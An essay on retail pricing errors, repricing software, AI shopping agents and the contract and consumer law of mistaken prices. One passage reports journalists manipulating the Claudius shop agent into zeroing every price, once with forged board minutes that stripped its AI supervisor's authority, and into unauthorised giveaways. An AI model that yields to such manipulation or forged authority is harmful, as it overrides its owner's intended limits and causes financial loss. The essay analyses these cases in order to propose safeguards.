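Once someone publishes the error, buyers tend to order in bulk. One Co-op customer learned of the Deliveroo prices from a website that called them a "glitch". She installed the app and ordered ten jars of pasta sauce, 15 bottles of squash and much else. The order arrived 15 minutes later, which left the shop hardly any time to notice the mistake and cancel. A simple safeguard is to hold any order priced below cost until a person has checked it.

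Some buyers can also profit from a wrong price by reselling what they bought or returning it for more than they paid. If the tills charge $200 for a coffee machine and the web shop charges $240, a dishonest buyer could buy the machine at the till and return it without a receipt. If the returns desk refunds the current web price, the buyer makes $40. The shop can prevent this by refunding only the amount on the original order.

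Price matching lets buyers use one retailer's pricing error at a competitor. Pick and Scroll reported that some people took Liquorland's $27 price to Dan Murphy's, a rival chain that promises to beat lower prices. Dan Murphy's *Lowest Liquor Price Guarantee* excludes prices that would break rules on selling alcohol responsibly, and states that these may include a competitor's error. Staff therefore have some grounds to refuse, but they have to recognise the error while a customer waits.

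In an undated forum thread, Australian Frequent Flyer's *Dan Murphy's and Other Wine Deals*, buyers describe getting Dan Murphy's to match another Liquorland offer. Liquorland had withdrawn the product but still displayed it on the page, and customers found out only when they tried to check out with several units. Dan Murphy's staff checked the page repeatedly and reluctantly matched the price. Liquorland's correction was itself a partial update that had reached the checkout but not the page, which was all a rival's staff could easily see.

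### What an error costs

The loss from a pricing error is roughly the units sold per hour times the price gap times the hours the error lasts.

Seller_m5CFZOyYOWL8C, in *URGENT*, an undated post on Amazon's forum for sellers, describes listing a £599 product at £10 for one minute to see how the fees would change. Thirty units sold. That is a rate of 1,800 an hour with a gap of £589, so

1,800 × £589 × 1/60 = £17,670.

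The seller blamed bots. Other sellers doubted that the price was live for only a minute, because changes take a while to appear on Amazon, and one thought Amazon's own software had promoted the apparent bargain to likely buyers. If the price was live for longer, the sales came more slowly, but the loss on the 30 sales was the same.

Another reply pointed out that the seller should calculate the loss from what it paid for the product. The seller would have received the £17,670 in revenue only if all 30 buyers had been willing to pay £599, which is very unlikely. Eighteen of the 30 orders had shipped, so if Amazon had cancelled the rest, the gap on the 18 shipped orders would have been £10,602.

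Sales per hour is the hardest number to estimate, because publicity can multiply it. Suppose a shop has 30 coffee machines in stock that cost it $150 each, and at noon it enters the price as $24 instead of $240. The shop sells two an hour until 3 p.m., when someone posts the price on a forum and sales jump to one a minute.

| Time | Machines sold so far | Shortfall against $240 | Loss against cost |
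|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00 p.m. | 6 | $1,296 | $756 |
| 3:12 p.m. | 18 | $3,888 | $2,268 |
| 3:24 p.m. | 30 | $6,480 | $3,780 |

The last 24 minutes cost four times as much as the first three hours. A shop that uses its normal sales rate to decide how often to compare prices will therefore check too rarely to catch errors that spread. It can add an alarm that pauses sales of the product as soon as five machines sell within ten minutes. Here, the alarm would go off at 3:05 p.m., after 11 sales and a shortfall of $2,376. A successful advertisement would trigger the same alarm, so a person needs to be able to resume sales quickly. Limiting each customer to two machines would slow bulk buyers without inconveniencing many others.

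### Programs that copy a wrong price

A repricing program checks competitors' prices and adjusts its owner's price to match or undercut them. When two such programs follow each other, one cut can trigger the next. Suppose two shops sell the same coffee machine for $240 and each program undercuts the other by 1%. After n changes, the latest price is

$240 × 0.99^n.

The price drops below the machine's $150 cost at the 47th change and below $24 at the 230th. A minimum price in either program would stop the fall. If one shop won't go below $150, the other stops at $148.50, because that already undercuts its only rival.

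Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) described the RepricerExpress fault as a self-reinforcing loop, which is plausible but not certain. At 1% a step, a price would need about a thousand cuts to fall from $240 to a penny. The fault lasted about an hour, so the programs would have had to cut the price roughly every four seconds, or by much more than 1% at a time. RepricerExpress's chief executive said afterwards that the company was still working out the cause. A fault that sent Amazon the wrong minimum prices would also explain the drop.

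Repricing programs can also spread an old price after a partial update. Suppose an agent raises the coffee machine to $240 in the web shop but leaves the marketplace listing at $200. A competitor's program undercuts the listing at $198. If the shop has its own repricing program, it may then cut the web shop price, which the agent had updated correctly, to about $196. Correcting the marketplace listing doesn't undo the competitor's cut, which could last until the competitor's program next raises its price. The shop should therefore suspend its repricing program during a price change, as it would the nightly copying job.

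### Agents that gave goods away

Customers can also persuade an AI agent to lower a price, as they did with Claudius in Anthropic's office shop during a month-long experiment called Project Vend. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos*, an AI-generated entry in its incident database, lists unauthorised giveaways, instructions to pay into an account that didn't exist, and losses of more than $200.

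Anthropic then moved the experiment to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where nearly 70 journalists talked to Claudius on Slack. They twice persuaded it to set every price to zero, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The first time, they convinced it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they showed it fake minutes saying that the board had suspended the authority of its supervisor, another AI. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, which were given away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

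Adding an AI supervisor didn't prevent the second giveaway, because Claudius accepted meeting minutes that removed the supervisor's authority. A separate program that refuses any price below cost would have protected the shop whatever argument Claudius accepted, though the owner would need another way to approve a real clearance sale.

In these experiments, many of the customers were trying to cause trouble, and the models used are now old. Luna's refusal to bargain over a hoodie at Andon Market is very weak evidence that a current agent doesn't give in to everyone who asks. None of the giveaways was a partial update.

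Buying agents can lose money too. In November 2025, Microsoft and Arizona State University reported on hundreds of AI agents in a simulated marketplace. The agents were easy to manipulate, fell for scams and were bad at comparison shopping, according to OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so today's shopping agents are probably better at comparing prices.

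Better shopping agents would make a partial price update more harmful to a shop. An agent looking for the cheapest coffee machine will choose the listing that still has the old $200 price, even if it doesn't recognise the mistake. A popular shopping assistant could send thousands of people to that listing within minutes by answering ordinary requests for a good price, whereas a forum post can do so only after someone has found the error and written about it. Adobe expects AI-assisted traffic to American retail sites this holiday season to be 130% higher than a year earlier, according to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026).

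### Prices that no shop posted

Shopping assistants also quote prices that aren't on the shop's own website. The News International describes a test by BeSeenByAI, a company that helps websites appear in AI answers. BeSeenByAI's researchers took 136 sites where they could find no price and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity what each brand charged. The assistants gave a price in 78.5% of their answers.

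Those prices weren't necessarily wrong, because an assistant may have found a genuine price on a review site. About a third of the answers didn't cite the brand's own site at all. The researchers also checked 38 cases in which the assistants appeared to give different prices:

| Reason for the difference | Cases |
|---|---|
| Different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| Wrong price for the right company | 10 |
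| A different company with the same name | 6 |
| Practically the same price | 4 |
| An error by the researchers | 1 |

16 of the 38 were plainly wrong, and most of the rest were misunderstandings about what the buyer would get for the money. BeSeenByAI sells services to fix this problem and ran the test only once. The references to plans and billing periods suggest that many of the sites sold subscriptions, which are harder to price than a single product such as a coffee machine.

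In a separate study, Product.ai checked 913 answers against current listed prices and found that 85% were correct. The median error among the wrong answers was $300, more than the price of the coffee machine, so the sample presumably included much more expensive products.

A buyer may see an outside assistant's answer as another listed price, but the shop can't update that answer. An assistant can still repeat last month's $200 after the shop has completed its register and made five successful updates. The shop can, however, make the right price easier to find. BeSeenByAI's assistants disagreed about a sixth as often when the price was clearly visible on the page as when it wasn't. Some of the pages without a readable price loaded it through a script that simple page-reading programs never run.

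### Bargain-seeking and exploitation

Most people who pay a wrong price are only looking for a good deal. A shopper who reads $200 on a label and pays $200 can't know that the owner wanted $240. Many who took the "2 for $14" offer on Uber Eats couldn't know it was a mistake either, since supermarkets do run generous promotions. Some of them moved money out of linked accounts to avoid the later charges, but they were protecting the price they had agreed to at checkout.

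Exploitation begins when the buyer believes the price is a mistake and tries to profit before the seller can correct it. CW Scanner came close to saying this in its post about the $27 packs. After the RepricerExpress fault, The Conversation described people boasting online about hundreds of bargains, including things they said they didn't need. One buyer who took Liquorland's price to Dan Murphy's filled a trolley before asking for the discount and chose the busiest checkout, expecting less resistance.

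Many cases fall in between. The man who paid £3.29 for his Co-op groceries was surprised that the order arrived, so he had probably suspected an error, but he planned to give most of the food to a food bank. The size of the discount and the quantity ordered are clues to what a buyer knew, though neither is proof.

When software does the buying, the buyer's intent is that of the person who set it up. Someone who asks an agent for the cheapest coffee machine is looking for a bargain, even if the agent finds a pricing error, but someone who programs it to watch for prices 80% below normal and order as many units as possible is planning to profit from mistakes. In the Quoine case, about software that traded cryptocurrency at mistaken prices, Singapore's courts also considered what the programmer knew.

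## When a seller is bound by a mistaken price

A shop that mistakenly prices a $240 coffee machine at $24 can cancel a customer's order if no contract exists yet. If a contract exists, the shop has to show a *unilateral mistake*, an error by only one party that may let that party get out of the contract. Courts developed most of these rules before software set prices, and they have only begun to apply them to programs that trade without human supervision.

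### When an order becomes a sale

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance. In most countries, a displayed price only invites customers to make offers of their own, which lawyers call an *invitation to treat*. In the English case of Fisher v Bell (1961), a shopkeeper put a flick knife with a price ticket in his window, and the judges held that he hadn't offered it for sale. The rule protects sellers with limited stock. If a web page were an offer, a shop with 30 coffee machines could owe one to each of 500 people who clicked "buy".

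Online, the buyer normally makes the offer by placing an order, and the shop can accept or refuse it. At a till, the buyer makes the offer by presenting the goods.

A listing can itself be a binding offer. In a 2004 ruling reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered an eBay listing for a 15-carat diamond bracelet, with bids starting at one euro. It held that the seller had made a binding offer to whoever bid the most before the auction closed, and eBay's terms described the listing the same way. American courts sometimes treat an advertisement as an offer if it is so definite that it leaves nothing to negotiate.

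Acceptance doesn't require a human being. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), both sides agreed that, on the face of it, a contract arose each time the seller's system recorded an order as a "successful transaction". In the United States, under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of it or reviewed its terms. A shop therefore can't escape a sale just because none of its staff saw the order.

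Many online shops say in their terms of sale that the confirmation email only acknowledges the order and that the shop accepts it by sending the goods. Staff then have until dispatch to notice a wrong price. The email has to match the terms, because a message saying the order is accepted may well count as acceptance. Postponing acceptance until dispatch gives staff little time to catch a mistake if the shop delivers groceries in 15 minutes.

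A shop can also reserve a right to cancel mispriced orders, but only if the contract includes it. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, had posted a notice on its website saying that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held that this notice had never become a term of the contract. Quoine had presented it as a summary of risks and hadn't told users that it changed their agreement, which described completed orders as irreversible. The court also refused to read the notice as letting Quoine cancel any trade it considered unreasonable. A shop should put its cancellation clause in the terms that buyers accept at checkout, though a consumer court may still reject a clause that is too one-sided.

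### What the buyer knew

Once a contract exists, a party generally has to keep it even if it made a mistake, because otherwise nobody could rely on a deal. The main exception in English law applies when the buyer knows that the seller doesn't mean what the offer says. In Hartog v Colin & Shields (1939), a firm offered Argentine hare skins at a price per pound when it meant a price per piece. The trade priced skins by the piece, and the parties had done the same in their earlier talks, so the buyer must have noticed the mistake. The court held that there was no contract.

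English law is less clear on whether the seller must prove that the buyer knew of the mistake, or only that a reasonable buyer would have known. The Singapore appeal judges examined this question closely in Digilandmall because the trial judge had held that it was enough that the buyer should have known.

On 8 January 2003, an employee of a company related to Digilandmall was working on a training template when he accidentally changed the price of a Hewlett-Packard laser printer to S$66 on three websites. Two of the sites had listed it at S$3,854 and the other at S$3,448. He also accidentally changed the product's name to the number "55". The company didn't notice until five days later, when a customer called to ask whether the price was right. By then, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Selling them at S$66 would have brought in about S$15.5 million less than selling them at S$3,854.

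In the Singapore High Court case *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004), six friends sued to enforce orders for 1,606 printers that they had placed in the middle of the night. An acquaintance had told one of them in an online chat that the price was probably a mistake. When asked how many he meant to buy, he answered "as many as I can!"

The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled against the friends, holding that a contract is void if the buyer actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term, such as the price. A court can infer that knowledge from the circumstances, including the buyer's education and what a reasonable person would have realised. A buyer who deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing. If the buyer should have known but didn't, the contract stands, although a court may set it aside if the buyer also behaved improperly, for instance by suspecting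 an error and keeping quiet about it.

The difference between a void contract and one that a court may set aside matters if the buyer has resold the goods. Nobody can acquire rights under a void contract, so even an innocent person who bought one of the printers from the friends could have lost it. A court that sets a contract aside can protect such a person.

The friends' own research counted against them, because several had looked up the printer online, found that it normally cost about US$2,000, and worked out their profit. One argued that finding the S$66 price on a second website had reassured him. The judges weren't persuaded, partly because he knew that the two sites were related. When one company runs both sites, a matching price may only show that the company copied its error.

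This makes it harder for a seller to escape a wrong price caused by a partial update than one caused by a misplaced decimal point. A buyer who finds a coffee machine at $200 in one place and $240 in another has no particular reason to suspect a mistake, since shops often charge different prices in different channels. If the second price is $24, the difference is evidence that the buyer knew of the mistake.

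### Errors an honest buyer could not see

German and American law sometimes release a seller from a mistaken price even if the buyer didn't suspect the mistake. Ackermann (2013) describes the leading German case, decision VIII ZR 79/04 of the Federal Court of Justice (2005). An employee set the price of a notebook computer at €2,650 and entered it in the company's stock-management system. Software then transferred the price to the website's product database, but an error in the transfer caused the site to show €245.

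A customer ordered the notebook, the shop's system confirmed the order automatically, and the shop delivered it. When the shop discovered the error, it demanded the notebook back and offered to refund the €245. The court sided with the shop, treating the corrupted price as a slip in expressing what the seller meant, much like a typing error. The slip occurred before the customer ordered, but it carried over into the automatic acceptance.

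The seller had to prove its mistake, but not that the customer had noticed it. *Bürgerliches Vermögensrecht*, a set of teaching materials from Saarland University, explains that German law puts this burden of proof on the party resisting the claim. A record showing that somebody had entered €2,650 is good evidence. The seller must also act without undue delay once it discovers the error. If the buyer couldn't have known about the error, the seller must compensate them for expenses wasted because the sale was cancelled. According to guidance from bevh, Germany's e-commerce association, the seller's message needn't contain the legal term for avoiding a contract but must tell the buyer what went wrong, such as a wrong entry or a system fault.

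Under German law, a seller that states the price it intended normally remains bound, even if it chose that price because of a bad calculation. When several people share a job, the person who makes the mistake may not be the one whose statement forms the contract. Ackermann also criticises the notebook decision, arguing that the court attributed the mistake to the seller without openly addressing this difficulty. The same difficulty arises when a shop delegates the job to software.

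If the buyer recognised the error, the German duty of good faith gives the seller a further defence. In a case at the appeal court in Düsseldorf (OLG Düsseldorf), an insulation company sued for ten petrol generators that a web shop had priced at €24 each before tax. The company had no use for them in its own business, and its managing director had recognised the price as a mistake before ordering.

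The Supreme Court of California's *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001) concerned a newspaper advertisement that gave one car's price for another. LexPlug's *Donovan v. RRL Corp. II* explains that a Lexus dealer asked the paper to advertise a 1994 Jaguar for $25,995. The paper's staff mistakenly gave that price for a 1995 model, which the dealer wanted to sell for about $37,995. Brian Donovan came to see the car and agreed to pay the advertised price, but the dealer refused to sell.

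California's Vehicle Code forbids a dealer to refuse to sell a car at its advertised price while the car remains unsold, unless the advertisement set a time limit that has passed. The Supreme Court of California therefore treated the advertisement as an offer, which Donovan had accepted. But it let the dealer cancel the contract, even though Donovan had no reason to know of the mistake. The dealer had acted in good faith, and its failure to check the newspaper's proofs was ordinary carelessness, which wasn't enough to make the dealer bear the risk of the mistake. Because the price was 32% too low and about $9,000 below what the dealer had paid for the car, the court considered it unconscionable, or grossly unfair, to enforce the sale.

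The table compares what a seller has to prove in each country once a contract exists.

| Law | What the seller must prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| England | The buyer knew, or possibly should have known, of a mistake about a term such as the price | No contract |
| Singapore, common law | The buyer knew of a mistake about a fundamental term | No contract |
| Singapore, equity | The buyer should have known and behaved improperly | The court may set the contract aside |
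| United States, in most states | A serious mistake whose risk the seller didn't bear, and either the buyer had reason to know or enforcement would be unconscionable | The seller may cancel |
| Germany | The stated price differs from the one the seller meant to state | The seller may cancel promptly, but may owe the buyer wasted expenses |

### Trades that nobody saw

All of these rules assume that somebody intended one price and stated another, or that somebody noticed. Quoine's dispute with B2C2, a trading firm, tested them on contracts between two programs. It began with a partial update, although the change concerned passwords and not prices:

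1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the login passwords for several critical systems on its exchange. By an oversight, it didn't make the matching changes to the program that placed its own orders.
2. That program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. By one estimate, Quoine accounted for about 98% of the trades that kept its market supplied with orders. Over the next six days, the existing orders ran down.
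3. On 19 April, so few orders were left that the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans of ether. It began buying ether for them automatically, at the best price available.
4. B2C2's software normally based its prices on other orders on the exchange. With too few to go on, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04.

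The two customers paid roughly 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine reversed the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades.

One of their reasons was that the mistake didn't concern a term of the trades. The customers had ordered the exchange's software to buy at the best available price, and it had done that. Their mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. The judges compared this to an English case from 2008 in which the oil company Statoil settled a claim for a ship's delay. Its employee had miscalculated the amount because he thought the ship had finished unloading on 13 October, not 24 October. The other side noticed the error and said nothing, but the settlement still bound Statoil because the unloading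 date wasn't one of its terms.

The majority also considered what would follow if the mistake did count. B2C2's software was *deterministic*, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so the judges examined the state of mind of the person who had programmed it, a B2C2 director named Maxime Boonen. They asked whether he had known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and whether he had meant to profit from that. Their inquiry covered the period from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, so that a person who discovers an error and leaves the software running can't plead ignorance.

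Boonen had set the fallback price because his software needed a price to keep working when orders ran out. He had reduced it from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge found that Boonen thought such trades unlikely and hadn't planned to exploit anyone's error, and the majority accepted these findings.

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them. The answer was clearly that something had gone wrong, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance objected to a test that asked whether Boonen had known in advance that only a fundamental mistake could lead to a trade at his fallback price, saying that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have based relief on equity, so that a court could refuse it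 if the bitcoin had already passed to an innocent buyer.

### Agents whose choices nobody programmed

The majority's method depends on tracing an output to a programmer's decision. This isn't possible with a language-model agent, because it can choose different steps on two runs of the same task, and nobody at the company that trained it considered the price of a coffee machine. The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". No reported judgment seems to have applied the law of mistake to such an agent yet, so what follows is an argument from the existing cases.

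Suppose a shopper tells her agent to buy the cheapest coffee machine of a certain model, and it orders one at $24. The majority referred to "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer, and here that person is most obviously the shopper. But she may know nothing about the price until the machine arrives. If only her knowledge counts, using an agent leaves her better off than comparing the prices herself, because then she would have known the price was a mistake. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two scholars whom the judges quoted, warned that automated traders could become immune to the rule in this way.

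The agent's log might change the answer. It may list 20 other shops that charge about $240, or even contain a statement that $24 is probably an error. In Digilandmall, one of the six buyers had asked his brother to order printers for him, and the court attributed the brother's knowledge to him. A court couldn't apply that rule directly to a program, because a program isn't a person who can legally hold knowledge for someone else. It could still reach the same result by analogy, and would have good reason to, since the shopper delegated the step at which a human buyer would have noticed the error. If the agent shows her a warning and she approves the purchase anyway, the court doesn't need the analogy, because she has the knowledge herself.

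The buyer's instructions matter as well. Software set up to profit from pricing errors by buying in bulk whenever a price drops by 80% will also buy during genuine clearance sales. The judgment in Quoine states the test in two ways, which could lead to different results for the software's programmer. One passage requires the programmer to know that only a mistaken party would "ever" agree to the price, and this programmer can't know that because a seller holding a clearance sale would agree to it too. Under the next passage, it is enough that the programmer expected that a mistake might arise and designed the program to exploit it, as this one probably did. A court that wanted to stop this kind of buying would presumably rely on the second passage.

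The seller's position depends a lot on how much freedom the owner gave the agent. If she told it to charge $240 and it wrote $24, her position is close to Digilandmall's, where an employee altered a price without authority and the shop displayed a price it didn't intend. If she instead told the agent to set competitive prices and it copied a rival's mistaken $24, the agent stated the price it had selected, and she was wrong only about how well it would do the job. Her mistake then looks more like that of the customers in Quoine, who had assumed that the exchange would work, or like the bad calculation that German law doesn't excuse. Giving an agent full control over prices, as Andon Labs did with Luna, may therefore weaken the owner's case for mistake. A written price range would help, because a price outside it is plainly one the owner didn't intend.

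Mance's test avoids most of these difficulties. The court considers what a reasonable person would have made of the sale, so it doesn't need to identify whose state of mind lay behind either program. The test comes from a dissent and isn't binding, but I expect courts to move towards it if agents start making many contracts with each other. It would help sellers only when the error is glaring; a reasonable buyer wouldn't conclude from a $200 price on a coffee machine that the shop's systems had failed.

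### Statutes on automated contracts

Legislation fills only some of these gaps. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act dates from 1999, but its official comments anticipate programs that learn from experience and allow courts to treat them as "electronic agents". Section 14 therefore probably covers a sale between a shop's agent and a shopper's agent. It confirms that such a contract can exist but does not settle what happens when the price is wrong.

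Section 10 deals with errors, but it offers a mispriced seller very little. It applies when an electronic record changes or goes wrong in transmission between the parties, and it has three main rules:

- If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can escape an error that the procedure would have revealed to the other.
- An individual who makes an error while dealing with a company's program can undo it if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them.
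- In all other cases, the ordinary law of mistake and the parties' contract apply.

A pricing error that arises between the shop's master record and its tills is not an error between the shop and the buyer, so the shop can rely only on the ordinary law of mistake. The rule for individuals protects a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 if the checkout didn't ask her to confirm the order. It refers to an error "made by the individual", so it may not protect her if her own agent mistakenly orders 11 machines. A shop and a marketplace could use the rule on procedures by agreeing to check a version number with every price.

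UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the UN General Assembly endorsed on 4 December 2024, addresses agents more directly. UNCITRAL is the UN body that drafts model commercial laws, which have no force until a country enacts them. The Model Law's definitions cover systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner". The concern, according to an UNCITRAL working paper, is that the output of autonomous AI can be hard to explain and to trace to any particular party's will.

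Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, so there is no need to look for a programmer. Under Article 8, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it.

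Article 8 would give sensible results for the coffee machine. The shop couldn't reasonably have expected a price of $24, and most buyers would realise this, so they couldn't insist on it. A buyer who paid a leftover price of $200 could keep the machine, because that price wasn't surprising. The journalists who persuaded Claudius to set every price to zero couldn't insist on those prices, since they knew its owner hadn't planned to give the stock away. The article leaves open whether a buyer "could reasonably be expected to have known" something that appears only in her agent's log.

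Courts may not apply it for years. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's older model law on electronic commerce, and the Commonwealth has drafted its own model law to help its members adopt UNCITRAL's newer ones.

Businesses can also settle the question by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a May 2026 working draft of standard terms for doing so between businesses. It is being drafted at the European Law Institute, which hasn't approved it. For consumers, the institute adopted model rules on digital assistants in 2025, but neither text binds a court.

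### A chatbot that contradicts the web page

A wrong statement can cost a company money even if it never becomes a term of a contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. The Canadian law firm Lerners quotes the reply, which said that he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page on the same website stating that the airline didn't reduce fares retroactively. Moffatt didn't open the page and bought a full-price ticket. The airline later refused the refund.

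Moffatt won on *negligent misrepresentation*, which means that a company carelessly gave false information and a customer reasonably relied on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed a duty of care to people who use its chatbot, and awarded C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions (Law360, *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*). The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

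Air Canada also argued that the correct policy was one click away. According to Business Law Today's summary, the tribunal replied that customers can't be expected to check one part of a website against another. This is the most useful part of the decision for partial updates, because a correct web page doesn't excuse the seller when its chatbot reads from an old table.

The decision has little authority. It doesn't bind other courts, and a law professor called its analysis rather superficial in an email discussion reproduced in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024). Air Canada might also have done better if it had given the tribunal the relevant part of the contract terms it relied on. Still, a court seems very unlikely to let a company disclaim responsibility for what its chatbot says while keeping the sales that the chatbot brings in.

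The tribunal compensated Moffatt for relying on bad information, so it didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can make a binding offer. If a chatbot only answers questions, a price it quotes is probably just an invitation for the customer to make an offer. If it can take and confirm orders, the confirmation may be an acceptance, and the shop would need to prove a mistake to get out of the sale.

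### The coffee machine in court

In the running example, the owner wants $240, the chatbot's price table and the shelf label still show $200, and the tills may hold either price. The table below gives the likely position in contract law for this example and for two cases where the agent has written $24 to the web shop.

| What happens | Is there a contract? | Can the shop escape it? |
|---|---|---|
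| The till charges $200 | Yes, at $200 | Almost certainly not in England, Singapore or the US, and possibly in Germany |
| The label says $200, but the buyer sees $240 at the till and pays | Yes, at $240 | It has no need to, though consumer rules may entitle the buyer to $200 |
| The chatbot says $200, but the buyer sees $240 at the web checkout and pays | Yes, at $240 | It has no need to, though the buyer might claim damages |
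| The web shop shows $24 and confirms the order | Yes, at $24 | Probably, if the buyer knew the usual price |
| The web shop shows $24, and under its terms it accepts only on dispatch | Not yet | It can decline the order |

The shop has no real defence when the till charges $200. The buyer had no reason to suspect an error, and the shop still earns $50 over its cost, whereas the Jaguar dealer faced a loss. In Germany, the shop could argue that its new price never reached the till because of a transmission error, as in the notebook case. The buyer could answer that the software in that case altered a price, whereas this till kept using one that had been correct. Even if the shop won, it would have to take back the machine and possibly pay compensation to recover $40.

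The chatbot's customer has a weaker claim than Moffatt, who learned the truth only after he had paid, because a buyer who sees $240 at the checkout can still decide not to buy. Her claim would be stronger if she had already acted on the chatbot's answer, for example by paying for a trip to the shop or returning another machine.

The $24 price may not be an obvious mistake, because some coffee machines do cost $24. A buyer who has never heard of the brand and orders one machine might honestly think it a cheap model, but that would be much harder to claim for a buyer who orders 30 or whose messages mention a pricing glitch. In an American court, the shop could also point to its loss of $126 on each machine, but a judge might not find that loss unconscionable for a single sale.

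In all of these disputes, the shop needs to show which price it meant to charge. The saved record of the approved change, which the shop already needs for reconciliation, would show that the owner approved $240 before the agent wrote $24. If the only record is the agent's account of what the owner wanted, the buyer's lawyer will be able to challenge it easily.

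## Rules on conflicting shown and charged prices

A shop that can get out of a sale under contract law may still be fined for the price it displayed. Contract disputes depend largely on what each side knew and agreed to. Consumer-protection authorities mostly look at what buyers saw and paid, and they can act even if no buyer sues. Their rules therefore cover buyers who have no claim under contract law, such as the customer who read $200 on the coffee machine's label, saw $240 at the till and paid it.

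### Australia

Under section 47 of the Australian Consumer Law, published on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), a business that displays more than one price for goods may supply them only at the lowest. Displayed prices include those on labels, in current public catalogues and encoded on the goods, as well as anything else that a person could reasonably take as the price. A shop that puts a $200 label on an item whose barcode scans at $240 has therefore displayed two prices, and it breaks the law if it charges $240.

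The definition probably covers web pages and chatbot answers too. If the chatbot quotes $200 and the web checkout then charges $240, the shop has probably broken section 47, even though the buyer agreed to pay $240.

An obvious error doesn't help the seller much either. In its guidance *Multiple pricing*, Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, treats it as a breach when a shop tells a customer that its online catalogue price was a mistake and sells only at the higher store price. Suppose the coffee machine's web page shows $24 by mistake. A buyer who knew the usual price probably couldn't enforce an order at that price, but the shop can't safely sell the machine for $240 in its stores until it corrects the page.

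Section 47 applies only to goods that the business supplies, so it doesn't force the shop to sell at $24. The ACCC tells businesses that display two prices for an item, even by mistake, to sell it at the lower price or stop selling it until they fix the error. Liquorland's refusal to supply the beer it had mispriced at its checkout is consistent with this. *Price displays*, from Tasmania's consumer regulator CBOS, adds that if a customer has ordered at a wrong price, the business must tell them before it processes the order and let them choose between paying the correct price and cancelling.

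Some prices don't count as displayed prices:

- A price that another price completely covers. If the old price is still partly visible, it counts.
- A unit price, such as the price per 100 grams.
- A price in a foreign currency.
- A catalogue price for a stated place or region, when the sale happens elsewhere.
- A catalogue or advertised price that the seller has retracted, if the retraction reached a similar audience.

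If the agent emailed customers an old price, correcting the web page may not be enough, since many people who read the email won't see the page. A second email to the same list would be safer.

Breaking the lower-price rule is an offence, with a maximum fine of A$5,000 for a company and A$1,000 for an individual. Liability is strict, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove intent. The law has a general defence for a reasonable mistake of fact, but a shop would have to explain why it was reasonable not to know what its tills were charging. If a shop overcharged customers by a total of A$1,200 on 30 coffee machines and a court treated each sale as a separate offence, the maximum fine for the company would be A$150,000.

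The regulator can also treat a wrong price as a false or misleading representation, which carries far larger penalties. According to *New $100 million maximum penalty for competition and consumer law contraventions*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the main limit on penalties for companies doubled to A$100 million on 28 March 2026. The limit can be higher if the company gained a lot from the breach or has a very large turnover.

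### Canada

Canada's rule is narrower but carries a possible prison sentence. Section 54 of the Government of Canada's *Competition Act* (1985, current to May 2026) makes it an offence, called *double ticketing*, to supply a product at a price above the lowest of two or more prices "clearly expressed" at the time of the sale. The prices must appear on the product or its packaging, on something attached to it or to its display, or on a display or advertisement at the point of purchase. The maximum penalty is a fine of C$10,000, a year in prison, or both.

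If the coffee machine has a $200 sticker on the box and a $240 label on the shelf, the shop must not charge $240. The rule is less clear when there is only a $200 label and the till shows $240, because the answer depends on whether the price on the till's screen counts as a point-of-purchase display. A price quoted by the chatbot fits the rule's wording less well, and a price the customer remembers from last week is not covered.

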